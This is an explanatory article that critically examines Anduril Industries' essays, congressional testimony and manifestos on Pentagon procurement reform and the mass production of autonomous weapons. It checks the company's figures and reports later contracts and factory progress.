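# Anduril Industries' essays on AI weapons and Pentagon procurement

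## Anduril and what it publishes

Anduril Industries is an American weapons company based in Costa Mesa, California. It makes drones, missiles, uncrewed submarines, surveillance towers and the software that connects them. Since 2021 it has published policy posts, testimony to Congress and two long manifestos. Nearly all of them argue that democracies need weapons that run on artificial intelligence, and that they need to buy them faster and build far more of them. The argument may be right, but many of its figures come from Anduril, which sells the kinds of weapons it recommends.

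An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is much of what Anduril sells as "autonomous". Its autonomous surveillance towers, for instance, detect and track people crossing a border, and guards decide how to respond. Whether a weapon should ever choose its own targets is a separate and much harder question than whether to use such towers.

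### The company

In late 2016 Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook in 2014, called Trae Stephens, an investor at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. According to *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, an interview in Arena magazine, the two had spent several years considering a real version of Stark Industries, the company in the *Iron Man* stories. It would be a defense company that developed products in-house and sold them off the shelf. In 2017 they founded Anduril with Brian Schimpf, now its chief executive, Joe Chen and Matt Grimm. They named it after a sword in *The Lord of the Rings*.

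Anduril sells off the shelf, which is unusual in the weapons industry. A company that holds a weapons contract directly with the government is a prime contractor, and the industry calls the few largest "the primes". Much of their development work runs on cost-plus contracts, which repay allowable costs and add a fee. Anduril spends its own money on a design first and then looks for a buyer, an approach that Rumage (2026), in *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*, calls product-first. Its criticism of cost-plus contracting is therefore also an argument for buying from Anduril. The company does not rely only on its own money, however. According to its announcements, the Army awarded it $99.6 million in July 2025 for a prototype command system, and it has twice taken federal money under the Defense Production Act to expand rocket motor production.

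Anduril's first product was a surveillance tower. A demonstration in September 2017 worked, DroneXL (2026) reported, and the towers' data layer grew into Lattice, Anduril's software for combining sensor data and directing groups of uncrewed systems. Lattice is now the core of the business. Anduril got much of its hardware by buying other companies. The Altius drones came from Area-I in 2021, undersea vehicles from Dive Technologies in 2022, and rocket motors from Adranos in 2023. The Fury, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, came from Blue Force Technologies, also in 2023, and won an Air Force production contract in June 2026. Other products, such as the Barracuda cruise missiles of 2024, did not come from acquisitions.

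Anduril's valuation has risen quickly. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, puts it at about $4.7 billion in June 2021, $14 billion in August 2024, $30.5 billion in June 2025 and $61 billion after the latest round, which raised $5 billion in May 2026. Sources differ on revenue. Robotics Press' *Anduril*, a company profile that credits the trade publication Washington Technology, gives $2.2 billion for 2025, up from about $1 billion the year before. The entry *Anduril Industries* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article from March 2026, gives $2 billion and a staff of 7,000. Even on the higher revenue figure, investors are paying about 28 times a year's sales. That price makes sense only if they expect much larger orders, which the essays also ask the government to place.

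In 2026 the Army combined more than 120 separate Anduril purchases into a single agreement worth up to $20 billion over ten years. The $20 billion is a ceiling, and DroneXL pointed out that the agreement came with no money at the start. It gives the Army a quicker way to order from Anduril.

### Silicon Valley and Project Maven

When Anduril started in 2017, much of Silicon Valley wanted little to do with weapons. Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory* describes defense technology at the time as "incredibly unpopular." The best-known example of this opposition involved Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. Google held a contract to help, and in the spring of 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter asking the company to pull out. Some resigned. In June Google told its staff that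 it would not renew the contract.

Anduril was already selling towers by the time of the protest, but the protest gave it something to argue against. If the country's best software engineers worked for firms that would not serve the military, or whose staff might revolt if they did, then the military had a shortage of engineers that money alone could not fix, and a startup full of willing engineers had a reason to exist.

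The complaint that big technology firms shun defense was never true of all of them, and it is much less accurate in 2026 than it was in 2018. Microsoft won an Army contract for combat headsets in 2018, the year of the Google protest, and kept it despite objections from some of its employees. Anduril's site lists partnerships with Oracle in September 2024, OpenAI that December, Microsoft in February 2025 and, in May 2025, Meta, which bought Luckey's company Oculus when it was still called Facebook.

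### What is on the site

On June 22, 2026, Anduril's site index listed roughly 200 news posts. Most announce products, contracts, acquisitions and military exercises. Many profile employees, and a couple are about stock-car racing, which Anduril sponsors.

Only twelve of the essays carry the tag "Policy". Nine of those appeared between January 2021 and March 2022, and seven of the nine deal with how the Pentagon buys technology. The earliest addresses the valley of death, the gap between a successful military prototype and a funded order for production. Another criticizes continuing resolutions, the stopgap laws that keep the government running on last year's budget and generally block new programs. The other two of the nine are about European defense. One of them, on NATO, was published eleven days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

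Three more "Policy" posts followed in 2023, and then Anduril stopped using the tag. It did not stop arguing. Essays from 2024 onward sit under "News" with the contract announcements, so a count of tags understates how much advocacy there is. The main items, in order:

- January 13, 2021: "DOD Valley of Death: Closing the Two Year Gap", the first policy post
- March 3, 2021: "Reward Winners or America Loses"
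- January 18, 2022: "Continuing Resolutions Stifle Defense Innovation"
- June 5, 2022: "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy", the first manifesto
- September 2023: Schimpf's testimony to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee
- December 6, 2023: Schimpf's statement for the Senate's AI Insight Forum
- December 19, 2023: "Why Replicator is critical for the future of defense", the last post with the "Policy" tag
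- August 2024: "Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy", the second manifesto
- October 28, 2024: "Artificial Intelligence is Key to Advancing Our National Security"
- December 5, 2024: testimony by Christian Brose, then chief strategy officer and now president, to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party
- November 25, 2025: "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built"
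- June 17, 2026: "Why We Choose to 'Fight Unfair'"

The Replicator post shows how closely Anduril's advocacy can be tied to its sales. In August 2023, Pentagon officials announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Anduril published its essay supporting the program that December. Eleven months later, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Anduril to supply software for Replicator. This was not improper, and a company that believed in the program would naturally bid for the work, but it means that an Anduril essay on whether a program is "critical" is not independent advice.

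### Rebooting and rebuilding

The two manifestos have nearly the same name, and people mix them up. *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, from June 2022, is about procurement, and Anduril calls it its mission document. It appeared less than three months after the main run of policy posts ended and covers the same subject. Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022) reproduced a passage on PPBE (Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution), the Pentagon's multi-year budget process. Anduril traces PPBE to Robert McNamara, who left Ford to become defense secretary in the early 1960s, and blames him for convoluted purchasing rules.

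*Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*, Anduril's second manifesto, is about factories and came out in August 2024 alongside a $1.5 billion funding round. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Takes Software-Defined Approach to Hyperscale Defense Manufacturing* describes a 32-page report. TWZ's *"Hyperscale" Weapons Factory Vision Outlined By Anduril* confirms the title, but Anduril's web version is called "Rebuild the Arsenal". Axios (2024) reported on August 8 that Anduril proposed a plant of five million square feet called Arsenal-1, with copies to follow. In Anduril's vocabulary, an exquisite system is a very capable, costly weapon that the military owns in small numbers, such as a stealth bomber. An attritable system is a weapon or vehicle cheap enough that commanders can afford to lose it.

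The verbs "reboot" and "rebuild" indicate the difference fairly well. Anduril uses "reboot" for the budget process, which it treats as a system that has stopped responding, and "rebuild" for something physical.

### The style and its readers

"Arsenal of democracy" comes from a radio address Franklin Roosevelt gave on December 29, 1940. The United States was not yet at war, and Roosevelt was asking Americans to make weapons for Britain and others already fighting. The idea of arming other people suits Luckey's politics as well as Anduril's business. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Luckey said that it generally makes no sense to send Americans to die for a country whose own people will not fight for it, and cited Afghanistan as proof.

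The rest of the writing is blunter. Anduril's 2024 manifesto, *Rebuild the Arsenal*, opens with "We need orders of magnitude more weapons." The audio edition of Anduril's *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, which Luckey presents, begins with the complaint that Tesla's cars use more AI than the military's vehicles do, and that Snapchat recognizes images better than any Pentagon system. It adds that the nuclear arsenal ran on floppy disks until 2019.

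These lines work better as rhetoric than as evidence. There is no accepted unit for how much AI a vehicle contains, and Anduril doesn't offer one. The floppy disks were real, but they belonged to a communications network that carries orders to nuclear forces, and an old, isolated machine is not obviously worse for that job than a new one. Still, the Snapchat comparison is clearly aimed at engineers who work on products like phone cameras that recognize faces. It implies that their skills are scarce in defense, where those skills might matter more.

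Anduril uses its mission document, "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy", to recruit engineers, advertise to buyers and lobby legislators. On its site, the company filed the essay under "Products" and "Anduril Life", the tag it puts on staff profiles and posts about interns, but not under "Policy". Yet Schimpf (2023) presented it by name to the House subcommittee as Anduril's approach, and told members that tinkering with the existing acquisition system would not succeed.

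Anduril reused the second manifesto even more directly. Its first section, "What We Believe", opens with a paragraph declaring that America's defense industrial base has failed. Brose began his written testimony to Congress in December 2024 with the same paragraph. Anduril had published it in August to accompany a funding round, and it entered the congressional record as expert testimony. The hearing also shared the manifesto's title, "Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy", but that is weaker evidence of reuse because politicians have borrowed Roosevelt's phrase for decades.

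### The company's outlook in 2026

"Why We Choose to 'Fight Unfair'" was published the same day Anduril announced the production contract for the Fury. By then its leaders were basing their arguments on an actual war, Operation Epic Fury, in which the United States bombed Iran for 38 days in 2026 and used up missiles faster than they were being replaced. *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (Stassis, 2026) reports Brose's conclusion that the country needs large numbers of cheaper weapons so that a war does not quickly use up its sophisticated ones. Brose had told The New York Times, more broadly, that today's military is the product of assumptions that are 30 or 40 years old. By October, Luckey was picturing missiles made in car factories and battles fought underground, according to *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground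 battles* (Terrill, 2026).

Anduril's tone toward rivals has also hardened. In December 2025 Semafor asked Schimpf about reports that Anduril products had failed. The company's standard defense is that failures are part of learning by trial and error. Schimpf added that established contractors were trying to knock Anduril down and would "fight dirty". That may be true, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the products work.

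Schimpf gives the most figures in his own version of the Iran lesson. He told Fortune (2026) that the United States fired roughly 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in four weeks, from a stockpile that the Pentagon had been refilling at about 90 a year. At that rate, replacing them would take more than nine years. Schimpf wants weapons that are easier to manufacture, and he also wants to secure raw materials such as germanium years ahead, because China has been buying up suppliers of critical minerals. However, the figure of 90 a year counts what the Pentagon bought, so it may reflect small orders rather than limited manufacturing capacity.

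## The argument for changing how the Pentagon buys weapons

Anduril began criticizing how the Pentagon places orders five years before the Iran war ran down American missile stocks. Its fullest statement is the mission document of June 2022. A condensed version, which Stephens signed in the journal War on the Rocks, contains most of the numbers. Anduril argues that under Pentagon rules, companies are paid for following a process, so they invest little of their own money. As a result, it says, few new competitors appear, and China gets new weapons into service sooner.

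### How process came to matter more than results

The argument starts with PPBE, the Pentagon's budget process. The military services decide what they will need years ahead, turn those needs into programs with multi-year cost estimates, and put them into the annual budget request. An official usually has to ask for money about two years before spending it. In a passage that Acquisition Talk reproduced, Anduril explains that McNamara wanted efficiency and predictability and did not expect the Soviet Union to out-invent the United States. Planning years ahead works tolerably well when technology changes slowly, but Anduril argues that it is the wrong system when a rival can surprise you.

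Anduril complains that under cost-plus contracts, taxpayers reimburse defense firms for every hour of work, long before anything works, and that the firms wait for detailed specifications instead of proposing ideas. When a project runs late, officials can either cancel it and lose the money already spent or spend more. In Janes' *Anduril's Luckey seeks to break the Pentagon's cost-plus contracting model*, Luckey complains that cost-plus contracts often penalize companies that find ways to finish sooner.

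The history is more complicated than this. Cost-plus contracts were common in the Second World War, and McNamara tried to replace many of them with fixed-price ones. GPS and stealth aircraft came out of Pentagon programs in the 1970s and 1980s, when his budget system, PPBE, was already running. Schimpf told Semafor that Anduril's approach is closer to the historic norm, in which the defense industry drove new technology. But several of the successes that Anduril celebrates in the essay, including GPS and the internet, began with government money, and Alan Turing broke codes as a government employee. PPBE clearly slows purchases, but it is much less clear that it stopped American companies from inventing things.

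### Checking the numbers

Anduril supports each link in the chain with a figure, and some hold up better than others.

- **Research spending.** Anduril puts defense firms' internal research at 1 to 4% of revenue, against 10 to 20% at large technology companies and 40% or more at startups. The low figure is about right. Lockheed Martin reported roughly $1.5 billion for 2021 on sales of $67 billion, or 2.2%. However, that leaves out research that the government pays for under contract, which is how most weapons development happens. The figure shows who pays for research, and says little about how much of it gets done.
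- **Concentration.** Anduril gives the ten largest defense companies "upwards of 80 percent" of the industry's revenue. This can't be their share of Pentagon contract spending. The top five contractors take roughly a third of that, and the next five are smaller, so ten firms could not reach 80%. The claim might be true of a narrower group, such as companies that build major weapons, but Anduril doesn't define "the industry".
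- **Single bidders.** Nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts have one bidder, according to Anduril. This closely matches a 2019 count by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which found that the Pentagon had awarded 67% of 183 major contracts without competition. Many such contracts follow an earlier competition, though. Once the Pentagon has picked a fighter jet, only its manufacturer can sell it more of them.
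- **Speed.** The United States takes 16 years on average to turn an idea into a working capability, and China takes under seven. Anduril credits this to a 2018 remark by Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, and doesn't identify the programs behind the average. It is hard to date the "idea" behind an American weapon, and harder for a secret Chinese one.

I would put the most weight on the single-bidder figure and the least on the comparison with China.

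### Selling finished products

Anduril proposes its own business model as the remedy, in which companies fund their own development and sell finished products off the shelf. It argues that companies should start from a military problem instead of a specification, and treat software as the main product. Stephens promises that this approach will do "more with less" and save taxpayers billions.

Anduril's first border tower is a small example of the model. The company built it at its own expense, with many parts from Home Depot, an early employee recalls in Colossus. After the tower helped intercept nearly 1,000 pounds of marijuana, Customs and Border Protection gave Anduril a pilot program. The company has continued to spend its own money on development. Contrary Research (2026), whose parent firm has invested in Anduril, puts Anduril's research spending at more than 60% of revenue in 2025.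 Taxpayers still pay for some of the expansion. A $43.7 million federal award in February 2026 is funding test-firing equipment, storage and tooling at Anduril's rocket motor factory in Mississippi, according to ASDNews (2026).

Suppose the Pentagon hires a firm on a cost-plus contract to develop a small missile for an estimated $100 million, plus a fixed fee of $8 million. If costs rise to $150 million, the government pays $158 million. The overrun doesn't reduce the firm's fee, though it doesn't increase it either, because federal law forbids fees that rise automatically with costs.

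Now suppose a firm spends $100 million of its own money on the same missile and sells the Pentagon 500 of them at $400,000 each. Each one costs $150,000 to make, so the sales bring in $125 million more than production costs, and the firm earns $25 million. With the same $50 million overrun, it loses $25 million. If the Pentagon orders none, the firm loses $100 million.

This protects taxpayers from overruns, but it isn't always cheaper. The government pays $200 million for the self-funded missiles no matter what development costs. Under cost-plus, it would pay for development and then buy the missiles. If it bought 500 at cost, the total would be $183 million with development on budget and $233 million with the overrun. At those prices, the self-funded missiles save money only if development would have run more than $17 million over budget.

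The risk of getting no order also raises the price. At $400,000 a missile, the firm needs an 80% chance of winning the order just to break even on average. If its chances are only 50%, it has to charge $550,000, and the government's bill rises to $275 million. In its policy posts, Anduril asks above all for dependable production orders, and this effect on price is the best reason to take that request seriously.

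### The specific proposals

"DOD Valley of Death: Closing the Two Year Gap" appeared in January 2021. The mission document proposes looser contracting timelines to close that gap. Anduril's own example is its counter-drone system, which went from prototype to production in 18 months, according to a July 2021 headline on the company's site.

"Reward Winners or America Loses" followed in March 2021. In the mission document, Anduril asks for competitions that are judged on working products instead of written proposals and always end in a meaningful contract. It also wants the Pentagon to reopen large programs to competition frequently. Schimpf (2023), in *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, called these contests "bake-offs". He told the House subcommittee that startups could now get research and prototype money more easily than ever, and that the remaining problem was production. He conceded that there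 could never be a true market for aircraft carriers, but argued that there could be one for sensors, undersea drones and precision munitions.

The January 2022 post on continuing resolutions is the least controversial. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) found that the Pentagon has operated under these stopgap laws in most years since the 1970s. The established contractors that Anduril competes with also dislike them. Janes reported that two industry associations had asked Congress in November 2021 to finish the budget, partly because stopgaps tend to prevent increases in production.

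Anduril argues more from self-interest in its March 2022 post on software data rights. These rights determine whether the government may modify a company's software or give it to another contractor. The government generally gets broad rights to software it paid to develop and narrow rights to software a company developed at its own expense. The mission document proposes letting vendors keep more rights on small programs and giving the government more control on large ones. It also proposes requiring common interfaces, so that different companies' products can work together, and letting companies sell software as a service.

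Eric Lofgren, a procurement specialist who writes Acquisition Talk, recommended the essay to readers but argued that if McNamara's system was the problem, the solution should include money that officials can move between projects. Anduril had blamed the budget process but mostly proposed changes to contracts. Lofgren also found the principle of "controlling defense budgets" confusing. A reader replied that Anduril meant more competition and productivity as well as self-funding.

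### Objections and replies

Under a cost-plus contract, auditors can see what the work costs, but a private developer selling a commercial product often doesn't have to disclose its costs. In the invented example, the firm recovers its development costs after 400 missiles. If the Pentagon buys 5,000 at the original price, the firm earns $1.15 billion on a $100 million investment. Something like this has happened with spare parts. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 parts from TransDigm, an aircraft supplier that often has no competitors, and found excess profit on 46 of them.

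In response, Anduril calls for competition. Schimpf told Congress that frequent contests for large contracts would force companies to offer high value at low cost. This is a good answer as long as there are rivals, but the Pentagon is often the only buyer, so a firm that loses a large order may leave the market. Mathews (2026), in *A turning point at the Pentagon*, wrote that the Army's $20 billion agreement with Anduril goes beyond small pilot projects with startups and raises new risks. The first order was only $87 million, but combining so many purchases from one company fits poorly with Anduril's advice to hold competitions often.

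A contractor's losses can also fall on the government. Lockheed built the C-5 transport plane under one of McNamara's fixed-price arrangements, and its losses on the plane helped bring it close to bankruptcy. In 1971, Congress guaranteed up to $250 million in loans to the company. Investors will bear Anduril's losses while it is replaceable, but if the military comes to depend on it, the government may have to rescue it too.

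That dependence is most likely in software. In March 2026 a military task force chose Lattice as its common command system for stopping drones, and in June the Army picked Anduril to lead a shared data system for its new command network. Because Anduril developed so much of its software privately, the government may have limited rights to change it or hand it to a competitor. Anduril proposes open interfaces as the safeguard, and some evidence suggests they work. In February 2026 it announced that its Fury jet had flown with software from a rival, Shield AI, as well as its own. But an open interface only lets other companies connect to Lattice, so the Army would still need Anduril to repair or replace Lattice.

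Oversight is harder to settle. Anduril wants officials to "measure outputs, not inputs", which would free companies from a lot of paperwork. That works if someone independent tests the weapons before the military buys thousands of them. Faster buying makes this testing more important, particularly for Anduril, which has had test failures.

The promise of savings is the least fulfilled so far. Contrary Research reports that the Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, an increase of 42%. That includes $53.6 billion for autonomy and drone platforms, four times the previous year's request. Congress may approve less, and cheap drones could still save money in the long run.

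### What the Pentagon adopted

The Pentagon was moving toward the procurement changes Anduril argues for before 2025. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics over the largest prime contractors to develop its first uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside fighters. Oliver Wyman, a consultancy, read the choice as a sign that the Pentagon wanted private capital and expected companies to share development costs.

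On November 7, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a larger change, an overhaul of acquisition. He told officials to look for commercial products first and to value speed, and he told the large contractors to invest more of their own money. He also put "portfolio acquisition executives" in charge of groups of related programs, with more freedom to move money among them. This is close to what Lofgren had found missing from the mission document. The overhaul left PPBE in place.

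Anduril tried to bring these changes about, though it may not deserve all the credit for them. Contrary Research describes policy as one of Anduril's products and reports that the company hired lobbyists in its first week. Anduril spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2024. The older prime contractors together have averaged about $125 million a year over two decades, according to Contrary Research.

Many of the ideas are older than Anduril's essays. A 1994 law already told agencies to prefer commercial products. In January 2019, an expert panel set up by Congress proposed portfolio acquisition executives, under that name. Congress created a commission to reform PPBE in December 2021, six months before the mission document. The Air Force was using the term "attritable" before Anduril was founded.

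The clearest possible example of Anduril's influence is a fund that helps new companies move from prototype to production. Congress created it in December 2021, eleven months after Anduril's "valley of death" post, and Schimpf later praised it. A month before the law passed, Anduril published "We Need to Bring Innovation to the Department of Defense. Congress Is Listening." The timing fits, but many other people were asking for the same thing. Anduril probably helped popularize these reforms, though there is little evidence that it caused them.

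### The new command and Project Meridian

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon plans to establish formally by October 1, 2027. It will have a four-star commander, its own budget and the authority to buy weapons. Most combatant commands run operations and leave buying largely to the Army, Navy and Air Force.

Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, reports strong criticism of the plan. One former Pentagon official expects "a fiasco financially", and Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, argues that the plan is meant to avoid oversight that autonomous weapons badly need. But the plan has a precedent in Special Operations Command, which has bought its own equipment under congressional oversight since the 1980s. That command was also an early Anduril customer and chose the company as a systems integration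 partner in January 2022. Whether the new command avoids oversight will depend on its testing and reporting rules, and the Pentagon has published few details.

In the same speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons and battlefields led by Luckey, Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich. Turse objects that it puts people who sell to the military in charge of planning what the military will need. Terrill reports that days before the announcement, Luckey called for unified command and control, with every sensor able to serve every weapon across the services and allied forces. Turse's objection matters here because Anduril sells Lattice to do much the same job.

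Hegseth's description of the project comes closest to an answer. He said it was "not about developing new strategies or new policies", and its task is to identify the "capabilities we must master". That offers some reassurance, since the group won't be awarding contracts, but not much, because a list of essential capabilities can shape budgets long before anyone writes a contract. Federal purchasing rules have long restricted companies from writing the specifications for a product and then supplying it, but a broad study of future war may fall outside those rules. Luckey may have useful advice for the Pentagon, but it could hear that advice without making him a leader of the study. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the study should finish in late January 2027.

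## The argument for mass-producing autonomous weapons

Faster purchasing helps only if factories can fill the orders. Anduril addressed that problem in its 2024 manifesto, and Christian Brose gave Congress nearly the same text that December. Brose (2024), in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, calls for a few thousand robotic ships and submarines, tens of thousands of autonomous aircraft and spacecraft, and several robotic ground vehicles for every crewed one, all within years rather than decades.

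### A war of production

Brose traces today's small stockpiles to the end of the Cold War. American planners stopped expecting to lose many ships or aircraft in battle, so they bought a few highly advanced systems and packed every requirement into each one, because they might not get another chance for a generation. A war with China would use up those weapons, and the side that replaced its losses faster would have the advantage. Brose thinks the United States may be ready for the first day of such a war, but not for the 30th or 300th.

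Brose cites war games in which the military runs out of critical munitions in less than a week. This is true of at least one important missile, but it describes the worst shortage rather than the whole arsenal. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, simulated a war over Taiwan 24 times. The United States fired its whole stock of LRASMs, a long-range anti-ship missile, within the first week every time, according to Sandboxx's *Anduril’s new cruise missile concept could be a boon for American airpower*. The United States expected to have only about 450 LRASMs by 2026, but as many as 3,650 of the JASSM-ER, a closely related missile for hitting targets on land.

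Other figures need similar care. Brose says China has more than 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity, but that estimate includes yards that build merchant ships. In *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026), Schimpf says of the Iran war that the United States "shot a decade of production in about three days." He gives no count for those three days, though his estimate that the war had used up about 30% of the Tomahawk stock is still alarming.

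Brose argues that more money would not quickly raise output of exquisite systems, even in a national effort on the scale of the Second World War, because they need scarce specialists, rare materials and a lot of handwork. When Ukraine used up American stocks of Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, officials expected replacements to take two to three years, and the manufacturer had to bring workers out of retirement.

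The Pentagon is now testing this claim. In early 2026 it signed agreements of up to seven years with the established missile makers. RTX plans to raise Tomahawk output to more than 1,000 a year, and Lockheed Martin plans to raise Patriot interceptor output from about 600 a year to 2,000. If they succeed, they will show that large, dependable orders can multiply the output of traditional missiles, though it will take most of a decade. Anduril would then be right that output rises slowly but wrong about how far it can rise.

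### Designing a weapon around its factory

Anduril proposes making different weapons that are designed for mass production. Brose argues that no manufacturing software will ever make a Tomahawk or an F-35 easy to mass-produce, because the difficulty comes from their original designs. He says engineers should instead start with parts that ordinary suppliers already make and assembly that ordinary workers can learn.

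For the Fury jet, Anduril chose a commercial engine, simple landing gear and mechanical fasteners that need no special tools. A test missile it was building for the Air Force used a fuel tank made by the same casting process as large plastic toys, and an airframe pressed like a fiberglass bathtub. Its Dive submarines let seawater flood most of the hull, so only the computers and other sensitive parts need pressure-proof containers. Anduril says commercial components and materials can make up nearly 90% of its products. Lattice is supposed to integrate these parts so that engineers can swap a sensor or a radio without redesigning the rest.

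Anduril has had trouble with mass production in its own factories. WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* (March 2026) draws on interviews with 37 current and former employees and contractors. In Atlanta, where Anduril makes the Altius drone, a customer's request for a newer radio could mean waiting months for parts, because Anduril was too small a buyer to get priority. Workers there also complained of misaligned wings, and some would have preferred conventional methods to 3D printing and carbon fiber, which Brose recommends. Altius is an imperfect test, though, since another company originally designed it.

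The savings from simple assembly may also be smaller than the manifesto implies. Schimpf told Semafor that labor is often a relatively small part of the cost of Anduril's products. Simple assembly would then matter mostly in an emergency, when a company has to hire thousands of people quickly.

### How autonomy is meant to cut costs

Brose's clearest example is air defense. Trained operators are scarce, so armies give them expensive sensors with the longest possible range. If Lattice combines the data automatically, an army can spread many cheaper, shorter-range sensors over the same ground without adding an operator for each.

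The physics of radar favors this idea. Other things being equal, doubling a radar's range takes about 16 times the power but covers only four times the area. Four half-range radars could therefore watch roughly the same area with a quarter of the total power. The army would lose some of the savings by paying for extra sites, guards and data links, and an enemy could cut the sensors off from one another by jamming the links. Finding places to put short-range sensors is also a problem in the Pacific.

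The savings come from automating the sensing, so a person can still approve every shot. Autonomy in the attack itself matters more for the tens of thousands of aircraft that Brose wants, because no air force has enough pilots to steer them all.

### The Tesla and the missile

Brose compares a car with a missile to show what modern manufacturing can do. One Tesla factory builds 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at $37,000 each, while Lockheed builds 525 JASSM-ERs a year at $1.35 million each. The factory makes about 400 to 500 times as many cars as Lockheed makes missiles, and a missile costs about 36 times as much as a car. Brose finds it hard to believe that the gap should be so large.

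Most of the gap in volume comes from demand. By Brose's own count, the Pentagon asked for 550 JASSM-ERs in its 2024 budget, so Lockheed was making nearly as many as its main customer wanted. Matching Tesla's volume at the current price would cost $280 billion to $350 billion a year. Small orders also raise the price, because the factory's fixed costs are spread over fewer missiles.

The products differ too. A JASSM-ER flies more than 500 miles, is hard to see on radar, carries a 1,000-pound warhead and has to work the first time after years in storage. Its factory also handles explosives, whereas an accident at Tesla wouldn't kill everyone on the assembly line, as a former Anduril employee told WIRED.

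Anduril's Barracuda-500 is a fairer comparison because it is a cruise missile with a similar range. Taiwan's state weapons developer, which plans to build it locally, has aimed for a price of about $215,000, less than a sixth of the JASSM-ER's. However, the Barracuda carries only about 100 pounds of payload. That is enough for a radar antenna or a parked aircraft, so it saves money against those targets. Ten Barracudas would cost more than one JASSM-ER and might still fail to penetrate a concrete bunker.

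This fits Anduril's proposal, which is more modest than its slogans. Brose told the committee that the country still needs exquisite systems and proposed "supplementing" them with cheaper ones.

### Promised output and actual output

Anduril planned to build nearly everything in one plant, Arsenal-1. Brose told Congress that it would employ more than 1,500 people and make tens of thousands of vehicles and weapons a year, not counting explosives and propellant. That August, he had set a higher standard, defining "hyperscale" as tens of thousands "of a given system", according to a news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

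Arsenal-1, outside Columbus, Ohio, finished its first Fury in July 2026 (Shillcock, *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*, 2026). By October 19 it had more than 300 employees, according to a company figure (J News Network, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*, 2026).

Arsenal-1 isn't late by the standard of Ford's Willow Run plant, which made B-24 bombers in World War II, so a slow start doesn't prove much. Brose says Ford repurposed car assembly lines there, but Ford built the plant for the bomber, starting in 1941. Production went so badly at first that people called the plant "Will It Run", and it didn't reach one bomber an hour until 1944.

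Anduril's claims about capacity are less useful. In June 2026 the company said its Fury line could already deliver up to 150 aircraft a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. The first Fury didn't leave the Ohio plant until more than a month later. Capacity also matters only if someone orders the aircraft. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* that the Air Force had cleared both companies' drones for production. The Air Force had earlier spoken of buying 100 to 150 aircraft in this first batch, so Anduril alone could fill it in a year if its figure is right.

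Anduril does seem to have moved quickly. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that Anduril finished its first Ohio-built Fury as General Atomics was just beginning to manufacture its rival aircraft. But the contracts don't fully follow the manifesto's software-first model. Novelly (2026) reported in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* that the Air Force is separately buying the software that flies the missions, and that six other companies are competing to develop it. A Fury may therefore fly combat missions without Lattice in control.

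The Barracuda is the best evidence of demand for mass production. Under a 2026 agreement, Anduril will deliver at least 1,000 of a ground- and ship-launched version a year, beginning in the first half of 2027, according to a company statement in ASDNews (2026). In *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW*, Singsit (2026) reported that the Pentagon signed a further agreement in July to expand Barracuda-500 production. A thousand a year is nearly twice the JASSM-ER rate that Brose criticized, but at most a tenth of what he called hyperscale.

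Anduril's rocket motors are furthest behind its promises. Janes reported that the company expected its plant in McHenry, Mississippi, to reach about 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026. Anduril says it opened a "full-rate production facility" there in August 2025, but WIRED's sources say only about half the necessary equipment was working at the ribbon-cutting. All the motors Anduril had test-fired by then came from an older prototype building. Almost a year later, four people told WIRED that mass production still hadn't begun, according to The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril’s Mississippi test site* (2026). Matt Grimm, the chief operating officer, said the plant "remains on schedule". Anthony Di Stasio, a former Pentagon official who oversaw a grant to the plant, wasn't worried, because he had ignored Anduril's public dates and assumed 2028.

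WIRED also estimated that by March 2026 Anduril had delivered at least four Dive submarines, several hundred surveillance towers, hundreds of Roadrunner interceptors and a couple of thousand small drones, not counting software and classified orders. If Arsenal-1 ever makes tens of thousands of systems a year, it will pass that nine-year total within months.

The Pentagon has also had trouble with mass production. Replicator, the program Anduril supported in its December 2023 post, reportedly delivered hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline instead of the planned thousands.

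Taxpayers are helping to pay for Arsenal-1, Anduril's factory, which costs about $1 billion. The company promised to build it with its own money, but WIRED puts the state's grants and tax credits at nearly $800 million.

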